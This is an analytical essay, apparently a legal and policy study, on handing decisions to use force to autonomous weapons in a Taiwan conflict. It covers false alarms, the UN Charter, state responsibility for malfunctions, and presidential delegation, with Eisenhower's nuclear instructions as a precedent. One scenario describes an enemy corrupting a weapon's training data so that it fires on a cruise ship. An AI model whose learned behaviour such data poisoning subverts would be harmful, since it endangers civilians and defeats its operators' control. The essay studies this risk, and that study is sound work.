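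An invasion is the most dangerous of the three, but it gives leaders the clearest choice. China would have to assemble hundreds of ships, fuel, ammunition and hospital supplies, and satellites would detect much of this. The United States saw Russia's preparations against Ukraine months before February 2022 and said so publicly. Leaders may still doubt what they are seeing, as many in Ukraine did, but they would have time to argue about it, and Congress would have time to vote. Landing ships halfway across the strait would have no innocent explanation. A sensor set to detect big ships moving in formation would rarely be wrong then, because nearly all such ships in the strait would be hostile.

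Paparo warned in February 2025 that Chinese exercises might soon be large enough to conceal preparations for an attack. If the rule is to activate the swarm when the fleet sails, an exercise would trigger it even if the ships were going to turn back. China could even stage such an exercise on purpose to find out what the Americans would switch on. It would be safer to activate the swarm only when the ships crossed a set line at sea, since the president could watch for an hour or two to see whether they did, but this would leave less time to sink them.

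A blockade would develop more slowly. China might announce that its ships will inspect all cargo bound for Taiwan, and nobody might fire for days. The Taiwan Relations Act describes even boycotts and embargoes against Taiwan as a matter of "grave concern" to the United States, but it does not prescribe a response. Leaders would have time to decide whether to send escorts with merchant ships, so the argument that only software is fast enough does not apply. The danger would start once the escorts sailed and ships manoeuvred within a few hundred metres of one another, each side trying to make the other give way. An uncrewed escort might classify a Chinese boat on a collision course as an attacker. During the US blockade of Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through after it had identified itself. An escort or blockading ship that acts on preset conditions could hold back in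 this way only if someone had anticipated the situation.

In February 2024 two Chinese men drowned near Kinmen, a group of islands that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast, when their speedboat capsized as Taiwan's coast guard chased it. China increased its patrols there but did not open fire. A 2021 Chinese law lets its coast guard use weapons against foreign vessels in waters that China claims. If an armed American vessel had been watching and a Chinese cutter had fired a burst ahead of it, the cutter's captain could have regarded the burst as police work, while the American vessel's software could have classified it as a hostile act. This would resemble the reef incident, except that both governments have already prepared for war over Taiwan.

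The ambiguous cases are harder because few of the people who ought to decide are involved, and because sensors cannot measure intent. Radar can count landing ships, but it cannot show whether a cutter is enforcing a fishing rule or testing the first step of a blockade. Harmless encounters also vastly outnumber attacks. China sends aircraft and ships near Taiwan almost every day, and Reuters reported that Taiwan detected 23 percent more Chinese military aircraft in 2025 than in 2024. Most alarms would therefore be false, as in the earlier example of approaching boats, whereas during an invasion most would be real.

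### China's own systems

China is building similar weapons. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligent" warfare, its strategists' term for war that depends on AI and autonomous systems. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces showed large uncrewed submarines, an uncrewed surface vessel, and drones that would fly alongside crewed fighters. Chinese military observers told the South China Morning Post that China could answer the hellscape plan with even larger swarms and advanced AI (Wang, 2024). Neither the parade nor these claims are good evidence of how well the systems work, because a parade shows only what equipment looks like and outside observers may be boasting.

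Even less is known about when Chinese weapons may fire by themselves. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, operate entirely without human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways people do not expect. Very few weapons would meet all these conditions, so the paper would permit a boat that fires by itself but has an off switch. The Communist Party insists on tight control of the armed forces, which is a reason to expect it to be wary of delegating to machines. But Chinese commanders also expect jamming, which would create the same pressure to give permission in advance as on the American side.

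### Deterrence against the risk of accident

The case for pre-delegation is that it removes China's best hope of a quick victory. Chinese leaders may risk an attack if they think they can jam the links, kill the commanders, or finish the landing while Washington is still debating. None of these would prevent a defense if the weapons could fight without further orders. The argument is strongest for a surprise invasion, because the stakes are enormous and delay could lose the war.

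Greggo, in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, calls the plan "a shaky attempt at deterrence". Strategic ambiguity is the long-standing American policy of not saying whether the United States would defend Taiwan, so that China fears it might and Taiwan cannot count on it. A swarm visibly waiting for a Chinese fleet makes the answer much less ambiguous. It also gives China a reason to destroy the swarm before it is active, which would mean attacking American forces at the start of the conflict. Deterrence also depends on the weapons working, which Replicator's record makes doubtful.

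Pre-delegation would make war less likely overall only if it prevented more wars than it caused by accident. As a rough example, suppose that the chance of a deliberate invasion is 2 percent a year and that pre-delegation cuts it by a quarter, to 1.5 percent. Pre-delegation would then have to cause an accidental war less than once in 200 years. The hypothetical patrol fleet whose errors led to war about once in 110 years would fail this test. If its commanders let it fire by itself on only ten days a year, its risk of accidental war would fall from about 0.9 percent a year to 0.025 percent. The real reduction would be smaller, since those ten days would probably fall in a crisis, when ships meet more often and leaders are less forgiving. None of these inputs is known, and an accidental clash might also stay smaller than an invasion.

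The United States would do better to place the weapons early and activate them late. Boats and launchers already within reach of the strait can deter an invasion even if a person must still turn them on, provided China believes the order would arrive. The president could send the order by several routes to crews on Taiwan's side of the jamming, who would then launch the drones, instead of relying on a radio link to each boat. During a blockade or a coast-guard dispute, the same weapons could be limited to watching, reporting and retreating, since a government that has days to think gains little by letting them fire first. China might still destroy the weapons before anyone turned them on, but the president would then know he was responding to an attack on American forces.

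## What does international law require when a machine starts the fighting?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". Otherwise a state needs authorization from the Security Council or the consent of the country where it uses force. Lawyers call these rules the jus ad bellum, and they are separate from humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

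The UN Charter's rules on the use of force apply whatever the weapon. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) said so in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that the Charter covers military AI at every stage of its life cycle. The rules are hard to apply to autonomous weapons because whether a state may defend itself depends on facts that usually emerge during a crisis, but people set the weapons' firing conditions beforehand.

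### Can programmers write the tests into software?

A sensor can register that a shell has hit a ship, but governments disagree about whether one shell is an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a use of force is an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious. On that view, a small use of force can break Article 2(4) of the UN Charter without giving the victim a right to use force in self-defence under Article 51. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that the United States rejects the distinction and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Programmers would therefore have to adopt one government's reading of the law. A vessel programmed with the American reading could return fire after a single shot, while one programmed with the court's might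 have to hold fire unless its government relied on unit self-defence instead.

Imminence is harder to judge in advance. The Charter mentions only an attack that occurs, but many states and scholars accept that a state may also act against one that is about to begin. They usually rely on a letter from Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, about the Caroline, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. Webster demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Roscini says it is still debated whether this standard is part of customary law. If it is, he would let a state rely on it only when an attack is unavoidable and too close for anything else to be tried. Others would let a state act at the last feasible opportunity before an attack, even if the attack is some way off.

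Deeks and colleagues doubt that a learned model could forecast such attacks reliably. The model would need many past examples, but since 1945 states have recognised relatively few armed attacks, and those differ greatly from one another. States also bluff, as Iraq did in the 1990s when it moved troops towards Kuwait. Software is better at detecting a cyberattack already under way, which leaves patterns in network traffic.

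Programmers could avoid much of this problem by making uncrewed weapons wait for the other side to fire first, which they can usually do. Leys proposes that a swarm of drones should accept the first strike unless human life is at risk. In his example, a swarm patrolling a disputed border detects that a missile battery has locked on to it, and calculates that it will lose 5 to 10 percent of its drones. The drones may take evasive action, but they may not fire until the missile has exploded. This rule fits Webster's standard, because a state that can accept the loss of a few drones does have a moment for deliberation.

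Force in self-defence must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative would be enough. A government can telephone the other government or demand an apology, but an autonomous vessel with no radio link has few alternatives. According to Roscini, if an attack is over and no more are likely, force counts as self-defence only within a reasonable time, and after that it is an unlawful reprisal. Software that detects a burst of gunfire would therefore also have to predict whether another will follow.

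Proportionality limits the response to what the defence requires. Militaries already use models to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. Deeks and colleagues think that weighing the overall harm to the other state against the aims of the defence is a harder version of the same problem, so a solution "may only be a matter of time". Roscini is more doubtful because he thinks necessity and proportionality are too abstract and depend too much on context to translate easily into code, though AI may help to identify incoming threats. Even if programmers managed it, he expects as many problems as advantages.

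The disagreement is partly about how much the software has to decide. An engineer could readily program a vessel to fire at only one ship and to stop when that ship stops, but deciding whether a damaged hull justifies killing four coastguards is a different kind of judgement. Leys suggests that if an attack threatens only the machine, and returning fire would endanger people, proportionality may require the machine to hold fire. This is unsettled, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, assumes that an attack on property alone can be an armed attack.

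### Prediction and explanation

Deeks and colleagues point out in their 2018 article that governments have struggled to code much simpler rules, such as who may receive welfare benefits or board an aircraft. The rules on force are more general, states disagree about them, and a new administration may interpret them differently from the last. Programmers would have to keep rewriting the code, and few of them have legal training. A government's choice of training examples would also build its attitude to force into the system. A cautious state and an aggressive one could both build systems that they sincerely considered lawful, and those systems would behave differently in the same encounter.

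Deeks and colleagues then ask whether a state may lawfully deploy a system whose actions it cannot predict. One answer is that the state must be able to foresee every step, which probably rules out all systems except those that follow fixed rules. The other is that the state may accept surprises if it is confident that whatever the system does will be lawful. Deeks and colleagues think the second answer might be acceptable, but they see a drawback. A state that uses force may have to explain itself to the Security Council, its allies and its own public, none of whom will accept "We went to war because the computer told us to".

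The second answer also seems circular, since it relies on legal limits that programmers cannot yet express in code. But they can write limits that are simpler and stricter than the law, such as never firing at a ship with people aboard. Deeks and colleagues recommend limits of this kind for automatic cyber defence, where they say software should do only the minimum needed to halt an attack until a person can assess the situation. They find it hard to imagine a state handing a computer the final decision to go to war, though they accept that automated defences might start an armed conflict without a decision to go to war.

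### Does an honest mistake excuse the state?

A state that uses force unlawfully must make reparation, but neither the Charter nor the general rules on state responsibility specify how careful it has to be. On a strict reading, a state that fires because it wrongly believes it is under attack has broken the law, however reasonable the belief was. Leys favours this reading because force cannot be necessary to answer an attack that never happened. In 2003, in a case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". Leys also favours the strict reading because investigators, who can ask a soldier what she believed when she fired, may be unable to reconstruct what led a learned model to fire.

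Governments have sometimes been more lenient. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and Britain, France, Japan and several other states seemed to agree. Iran disagreed and took the case to the ICJ, but the two countries settled in 1996, before the court ruled. Marko Milanovic, a scholar who has studied the question closely, tentatively accepts a narrow excuse for an honest and reasonable mistake in an on-the-spot defensive reaction, when there is no time to deliberate.

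That excuse suits a captain with a few minutes to decide better than it suits software, because the people who chose the software's thresholds and test conditions had months. In a later article of her own, Deeks asks whether the state behaved reasonably during those months. She tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. A state that builds a system that can resort to force should train the system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and review whether the weapon is lawful.

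Deeks would also require a state to have very high confidence in the system's performance, to have friendly hackers try to break into it, and to test it against an adversarial system run by the state's own forces or an ally. If governments think reasonable care does not require this much, she wants them to adopt a higher standard, which she calls "abundance of caution", for such weapons. She applies both standards to three hypothetical accidents involving autonomous armed underwater vehicles.

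In the first accident, the vehicles have passed their navy's normal tests and patrol indefinitely to defend the coast. Two foreign warships cross the state's territorial sea, as the law of the sea allows. The vehicles wrongly classify this as an imminent attack and sink both ships. Under strict liability, the state has clearly broken the law. Under a reasonableness standard it may not have, but it might still owe compensation. Deeks would require the state to prove that it took proper care. She doubts that it could meet the higher standard, because thorough testing should have exposed the fault.

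In the second scenario, a hostile state sabotages the vehicles by corrupting the data on which they learn to recognise threats. The vehicles then mistake a neighbour's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire missiles at it and at a naval operations centre on the neighbour's territory. If the corruption happened before testing, the owner is probably responsible, because it should have protected the data and noticed the effects. If it happened afterwards, the owner might plead force majeure, a defence for when events beyond a state's control make it impossible to comply with the law. But a state cannot use this defence if it helped to cause the event or accepted the risk, and it is widely known that attackers can manipulate AI systems. If the hostile state could foresee that the vehicles might fire missiles, there is a good argument that it too caused an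 unlawful use of force.

In the third case, each system follows its own training. One state's underwater vehicles approach another's just outside the first state's territorial waters and scan them with sonar. The second state's vehicles jam the sonar. The first group treats jamming as hostile and fires warning shots, and the second group treats any shot as an attack and sinks them. Deeks thinks a state might have called this force majeure in 2015, when such encounters were rare. Many navies now use underwater vehicles, so she concludes that it was unreasonable for either state not to foresee the clash.

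The vessel at the reef would probably fail her test too. In the American view, a warning shot is not a use of force, so the cutter's burst gave the vessel no right to defend itself. A navy that sends a vessel to patrol among coastguards should expect warning shots, so its mistake, though honest, was hardly reasonable.

### Is a malfunction a use of force?

The question of mistake arises when a state meant to defend itself. When a weapon fires because of a fault, the state has arguably not used force at all. Most writers hold that only intentional force breaks Article 2(4), though they mean different things by intention. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, distinguishes three versions of this view and rejects them all. The table applies these three versions and Buchan's own view to three kinds of accident.

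| What a breach requires | Wrong target in the intended country | Target in a third country | Weapon fires because of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to hit that target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Intent to use force against that country | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Intent to use force against anyone | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| No intent, if the state caused the harm | Breach | Breach | Breach |

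The best evidence that a use of force requires intent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which happened because the aircraft's crew had an outdated map. Several Chinese citizens died. China protested at a gross violation of its sovereignty and of the treaty on diplomatic relations, but did not expressly accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force. The Americans had dropped the bombs deliberately and were wrong only about whose building it was. If that was not a use of force against China, a missile that nobody meant to launch seems even less like one. Olivier Corten, a scholar of the law on force, adds that using force against a state implies trying to make it do something or stop doing something, and an attack by a faulty vessel serves no such purpose.

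Buchan replies that China also called the bombing a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. His better argument is that if intent were required, a state whose sailors had died would lose the protection of Article 2(4) because of a fault in someone else's software, and that proving what a government intended is close to impossible. He also cites recent official statements on cyber operations. None of them makes intent a condition, and Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected".

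This practice does not settle the matter, because the governments that condemned the bombing did not name the ban on force, as Buchan concedes, and statements about cyber operations may not carry over to missiles. But his argument about consequences is strong for autonomous weapons. A navy deploys them knowing that they sometimes go wrong, so it is reasonable for the navy to bear the legal risk rather than the people it might hit. At the reef, even the intent requirement might not help the vessel's owner, because the vessel did not malfunction and its navy intended it to fire at any ship that shot.

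Buchan uses causation to limit responsibility. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and the link between them must be close enough for blame to be fair. States describe this second condition differently. Norway considers how direct the link is, the United States asks whether it is "proximate", and Australia and New Zealand ask what the state could reasonably expect. Australia and New Zealand's test could produce an odd result. If a navy tests thoroughly and measures a small remaining error rate, its care would count in its favour under Deeks's standard, but its test report would also show that it expected some accidents.

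Leys notes that a government might also argue that the machine's act was not an act of the state, particularly if someone had hacked the machine. This argument is unconvincing for an ordinary fault. As Buchan explains, whatever a state's armed forces do is legally the state's own conduct, even when they exceed their orders, and it was the armed forces who deployed the weapon.

### May the victim shoot back?

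Even if a malfunction violates Article 2(4), the victim state may respond with force only if it has suffered an armed attack. Leys sets out the case that a malfunction is not one. In the Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ held that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack but supplying them with weapons cannot. In the oil platforms case, it was not persuaded that the mining of an American warship justified the American strikes, though it did not rule out that mining a single ship could be enough. An autonomous weapon that fires without a direct human order might be treated like a mine. A commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia decided that local clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even when people died. If courts treated malfunctions the same way, the state that owned the weapon would have to pay for the damage but the victim could not lawfully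 respond with force, which might keep an accident from escalating.

On the other hand, a crew under fire cannot tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and a missile does the same damage in either case. If the law made the crew wait for an explanation, their ship could be sunk before they were allowed to respond. A state could also disguise a deliberate attack as a software error. Leys himself expects people to be justifiably sceptical of a rule that damage by an autonomous weapon can never be an armed attack.

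The requirement of necessity offers a middle position. A crew may need to disable a vessel that is shooting at them, whatever the cause. Bombing its home port the next day is much harder to justify unless more attacks are likely, and they may well seem likely if the same navy has 20 other vessels nearby with the same software. In the case of the cruise ship, Deeks says the state whose vehicles fired should contact the victim immediately and may have to share technical evidence. If the victim believes the explanation, it should conclude that force is unnecessary. The owner would be more convincing if it also switched off the rest of the fleet, which it can do only if the radio links work or the vessels have a hard stop.

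A state that claims self-defence has to prove the facts, so it would also need records. Some weapons destroy the evidence. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, dives into the radar it is attacking and destroys its own data. Leys proposes that such a weapon should transmit its observations before it strikes. A vessel whose communications are jammed could not do this, so it would need a recorder that survives if the vessel sinks.

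Governments may still prefer to settle such incidents without deciding who broke the law. Leys favours the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's idea that a state should compensate the victims of its autonomous weapons without accepting moral blame. Leaders sometimes offer each other a similar way to avoid blame. When Iran shot down the American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump suggested that it had been a mistake by someone "loose and stupid", although Iran said it had fired on purpose.

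## Can a president hand the decision to use force to software?

A president cannot give a weapon more authority than he has. In the United States, his authority to use force comes from the Constitution, which lets him respond to an attack, and from statutes in which Congress has permitted force. Officers already use much of this authority on his behalf. Whether software can do the same depends on whether it carries out a decision made by someone with authority or makes the decision itself.

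### What the president has to give

The Constitution's drafters did not want one person to start wars. *Delegating War Powers*, a law review history, recounts that the first plan put to the Philadelphia convention of 1787 would have given the new executive the "Executive rights" of the old Congress. Several delegates objected that these might include powers over war and peace, and Charles Pinckney said this would create an elected monarch. A committee then drafted a clause giving Congress the power to "make war". When the convention debated the clause on 17 August, Pierce Butler proposed giving the power to the president instead, but the records show no support for him.

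James Madison and Elbridge Gerry then moved to replace "make" with "declare". According to Madison's notes, this would leave the executive "the power to repel sudden attacks", and the convention agreed to the change. The notes do not define a sudden attack or specify whether it must fall on American soil, and lawyers still argue about both.

The Supreme Court interpreted the power broadly in the Prize Cases of 1863. President Lincoln had ordered a blockade of southern ports in April 1861, before Congress met, and the owners of captured ships argued that only Congress could start a war. The court sided with Lincoln by five votes to four. It held that a president who resists an invasion does not start a war but is "bound to accept the challenge without waiting for any special legislative authority". It also held that whether the resistance Lincoln faced amounted to war was a question "to be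 decided by him". The ruling helps a president who wants an automatic defence, because it distinguishes answering an attack from starting a war, but it also assumes that a president has judged the facts.

Recent presidents have claimed more than the power to repel attacks. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* (2024) finds that the executive branch's reading of its war powers has stayed fairly consistent across administrations and has avoided serious challenges from Congress and the courts. In opinions on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that a president may use force without Congress if doing so serves important national interests and the expected nature, scope and duration of the fighting fall short of war. A president's lawyers can estimate the nature, scope and duration of a planned air strike, but they would be guessing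 about a fleet of uncrewed vessels that might get into a fight at any time in the next three months against an unidentified opponent.

### When others may decide for the president

No president can give every order in person. The Supreme Court held in 1839 that the president speaks and acts through the heads of departments, so courts generally presume that a department secretary's order is the president's. When a president passes on a power that the Constitution or a statute gave to his office, lawyers call this subdelegation.

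Under *Delegation of Functions* in the US Code (title 3, section 301), the president can authorize the head of a department, or another official whose appointment needs the Senate's consent, to perform any function that the law vests in the president. That official can then act without the president's approval, but the president remains responsible. The delegation must be in writing and be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the president can revoke it at any time.

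Section 302 of the US Code, *Scope of Delegation of Functions*, extends this power to delegate to every function the law gives the president, unless the law forbids delegation or names a particular officer to do the job. It also preserves any other power presidents have to delegate. They don't need to delegate explicitly when an official would normally be presumed to be acting for them, as with everyday military orders.

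Section 301 gives a president no clear basis for delegating the decision to use force to a machine. The Senate may have confirmed the admiral who commands a fleet, but it cannot confirm a program, and a president cannot revoke the authority of a vessel he cannot communicate with. His lawyers could still argue that he is only telling an officer which weapon to use.

Some decisions may also belong to the president personally. A Department of Justice memorandum on presidential disability concludes that the president generally cannot delegate functions that the Constitution itself gives him. ChanRobles' *The President as Law Enforcer* quotes Attorney General Caleb Cushing, who wrote in 1855 that the president alone grants pardons and is supreme commander in chief. In 1887, in Runkle v. United States, the Supreme Court held that a president had to judge for himself whether to approve a court-martial's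 dismissal of an army major. Starting a war seems to require the president's own judgement at least as much as dismissing an officer does.

But a commander in chief has to act through other people. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes Alexander Hamilton, who called the office "first general and admiral", and an 1850 Supreme Court decision that called the president's role as commander in chief "purely military". Generals and admirals routinely delegate. A sensible way to reconcile these authorities is to say that the president may let others decide how to use force, but must decide himself whether the country resorts to it.

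Official policy already reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* quotes a 2013 Defense Department report that gives the president "sole authority" to order their use, and a 2024 report uses similar terms. *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman 2023) discusses a bill that would also keep AI systems from making launch decisions. The standing rules of engagement leave commanders much more discretion over conventional weapons.

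Deeks's *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* examines the risks when presidents pass such decisions down. The public may not know whom to blame. The recipient may not do what the president intended, and junior officials are generally less alert to the wider foreign policy situation. If the power goes below the secretary of defense, control also moves from civilians to the military. Deeks found gaps in what Congress and even presidents know about existing delegations. A new president could therefore be responsible for a permission to use force without knowing it exists.

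### Eisenhower's secret instructions

The best-documented precedent is President Eisenhower's decision in the 1950s to let commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him. Researchers know the details largely because the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, spent years getting the documents declassified.

Advance authority to use nuclear weapons began with air defence. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian advised the government to arm its air defences with nuclear warheads and let the military fire them without asking first. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel reasoned that Soviet bombers might arrive before anyone could get the president's permission, and that small warheads exploding at high altitude would do little harm on the ground.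 Eisenhower signed the authorization on 18 April 1956.

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader policy, and officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the commanders of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic among the recipients. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, say that up to seven senior commanders held predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

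The instructions described the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, including a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air attack on a "major U.S. force", a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States. Eisenhower wanted to rule out a nuclear response to a minor clash. But the attack did not have to be nuclear, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks were overrunning his troops.

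Commanders also had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as the survival of their command allowed, according to the National Security Archive's description of a 1964 summary of the rules. They could act without consulting him only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. If the Soviet Union attacked only US forces overseas, commanders could strike the attacking forces but could not automatically strike Soviet territory. Their authority ended as soon as they could communicate with the president or his successor.

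Instructions to individual commanders added further checks. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gave Strategic Air Command instructions for a case in which officers had authenticated a nuclear attack on the United States and could not contact the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

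Eisenhower tightened the wording himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that letting a local commander decide was "getting pretty far out". He asked the deputy secretary of defense to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way. Only six or seven of them were to read the text, and they had to certify that they had shown it to nobody else.

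These precautions did not fully control what the commanders did. Eisenhower had insisted that they not delegate the authority further without his approval. But Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who studied nuclear command in the Pacific at the time, later reported that Admiral Harry Felt had given it to subordinates because his headquarters regularly lost contact with Washington. General Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, which the instructions did not authorize him to do. A program would not have exceeded its instructions out of conviction, as LeMay threatened to do.

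However, a program would have carried out a bad order more reliably than a general. By 1968 the plans provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, under certain circumstances. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing this so that commanders could respond to one country without attacking the other, and could answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. A general who received the old order might have refused to destroy a country that had not attacked.

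### What Congress knew

Congress seems to have known that such authority existed, but there is little evidence that it knew the terms. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at Strategic Air Command, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers note that the government should have published these delegations in the Federal Register but never did.

Members of Congress could also have read about the air-defence authority in a magazine. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, told U.S. News and World Report that the president had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft. Almost nobody reacted until the New York Times repeated his statement a year later. The Pentagon then clarified its rules to forbid officers from discussing the subject.

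During the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had approved the instructions in March. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recommended making a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. Scholars first wrote about the broader instructions in the early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported the release of the first official documents in 1998 and quoted unnamed sources who said that some pre-delegation still existed. It is not publicly known whether any exists now.

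The secrecy was meant to stop an enemy from learning the exact conditions and finding a way around them. But for decades it also kept most members of Congress from judging whether the conditions were sensible. An uncrewed fleet's firing conditions may also be secret, to stop an enemy from evading them.

### Is software a delegate?

Feaver and Geers think pre-delegation is legally sound because the advance instructions take the place of the order the president would have given. They are writing about human commanders, but their argument also supports the view that software is not a delegate. If the instruction is already the decision, the program only detects that the conditions have been met and carries out the instruction. On this view, a president who approves a gun that shoots down missiles has delegated nothing to the gun, just as he would delegate nothing to a fuse.

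Courts have taken a similar view of traps. In Katko v. Briney, a 1971 Iowa case, the owners of an empty farmhouse had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. It badly wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The court upheld damages against the owners because they could not lawfully have shot him for stealing if they had been there. By analogy, a president need not be present when a weapon fires, but the weapon may do only what he could lawfully have ordered on the spot. The vessel at the reef would fail that test if the president were relying on his power to repel attacks, because the cutter had fired only a warning.

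Deeks considers the opposite view in an interview in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. She says that using some autonomous systems for self-defence may delegate national security decisions to a machine instead of a military official. Her examples include a nuclear command system that judges on its own whether an attack is imminent, and a cyber system that responds to an attack by setting off implants it has already placed in the attacker's systems. In *Delegating war initiation to machines*, she advises states to check whether such systems comply with domestic laws on who may decide to use force.

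The argument is strongest for learned models. Suppose a president approves a vessel that fires when its model gives an approaching boat a hostility score above 0.95. Neither the president nor the engineers can list the boats that would score that high. If the vessel kills four coastguards because of a pattern in their radar track that nobody knew about, it is hard to say who decided to fire on them. The president decided to rely on the model, but the model scored this boat as hostile, and the engineers did not choose the boat or the occasion.

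Someone who thinks software is never a delegate could reply that the president accepted the risk of such mistakes when he approved the system. By that reasoning, he could sign a single order on his first day in office telling the armed forces to fight whomever the system classifies as a threat, and then claim that he had personally decided on every war that followed. He would have issued the order without deciding whom to fight or when.

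Deeks's view has a difficulty too, because people are also unpredictable. Eisenhower could not foresee exactly what his commanders would do. But commanders hold an office created by law, and they can explain what they saw and face a court-martial for what they did. Even when a commander acts unpredictably, a person has made the judgement, which may not be true when software does.

### How to tell the cases apart

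Software can carry out a human decision to use force or make the decision itself, depending on how people have set it up. It carries out a human decision when the order specifies the event that will make it fire and the person who signs the order can predict what it will do. Limits on the weapon's effects and a chance to recall it serve a different purpose. They give the president time to decide about war even if the first shot was a mistake.

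A trigger is specific if it describes something that a sensor can measure and the person signing understands. A missile heading for the ship above a set speed meets this test, but "hostile intent" does not because recognising it requires judgement.

Before deploying a system, officials could test whether the person who will sign the order can predict what it will do. They could show that person 100 recorded encounters and ask in which ones the system would fire. If the answers often differ from what the system does, the person does not know what they are approving. Systems that follow fixed rules should be easier to predict than learned models.

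Destroying a missile is a much smaller matter than sinking a crewed ship or striking another country's territory. Eisenhower made a similar distinction when he gave commanders more freedom over the high seas than against the Soviet Union. The ability to recall an attack matters more as its effects grow. Nobody can recall a burst of gunfire, but when the radio link is down, a permission to fire that expires after a few hours can partly replace recall. Under Eisenhower's instructions, by contrast, commanders' authority for the gravest responses began when they lost contact with the president.

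| System | Specific trigger | Predictable | Limited effects | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun set to fire at missiles | Yes | Mostly | Yes, unless it hits an aircraft | The crew can switch it off |
| Eisenhower's instructions | Fairly | Depends on the commander | Only for air and sea targets | Authority ends when contact returns |
| Vessel at the reef | Yes, but too broad | Yes | No, it kills people | None once the link fails |
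| Vessel using a learned hostility score | No | Only in tested conditions | No | Only while the link works |
| Boats set to attack large landing ships in a marked area for 12 hours | Yes | Mostly | No, but the area is small | Permission expires |
| Automatic cyber counterattack | Partly | Poorly | Unknown | Probably too late |

On these criteria, the ship's gun carries out a decision its users have made. The learned hostility score and the cyber counterattack come close to making the decision themselves. The boats in the marked area could sink ships and kill hundreds of people, but a president who activates them knows he is choosing to fight an invasion fleet, so he has made the decision himself, whether or not he needed Congress's permission.

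The vessel at the reef followed a rule that was easy to predict, so its users did make a decision. But predictability was not enough, because none of them had authority to start a war.

These criteria cannot replace legal authority, and no court has adopted them. They also have military drawbacks, because an enemy can jam the links and wait for a short permission to expire, or learn a narrow trigger and avoid it. A president might reasonably accept a broader trigger once a war has begun, because by then he has already decided that the country will fight.

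### Congress's own broad delegations

A president's decision to fight may rest on a broad permission from Congress. *Delegating War Powers* points out that presidents fought every major American war of the past 60 years under such a permission, including those in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. None of these laws started a war or ordered the president to start one. When Congress passed the 2002 law on Iraq, it knew the president would probably use force, but the law let him use the armed forces "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" against the threat from that country.

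This raises the same problem as a broad order to a machine. If Congress lets someone else choose whether and when to fight, it is debatable whether Congress has made the decision the Constitution gave it. The nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can give away its legislative power, is supposed to prevent this. But under the Supreme Court's test, a law generally needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. According to the history, Congress probably could not let a president start wars anywhere for any reason, but a law limited to a particular place or threat would easily pass the test.

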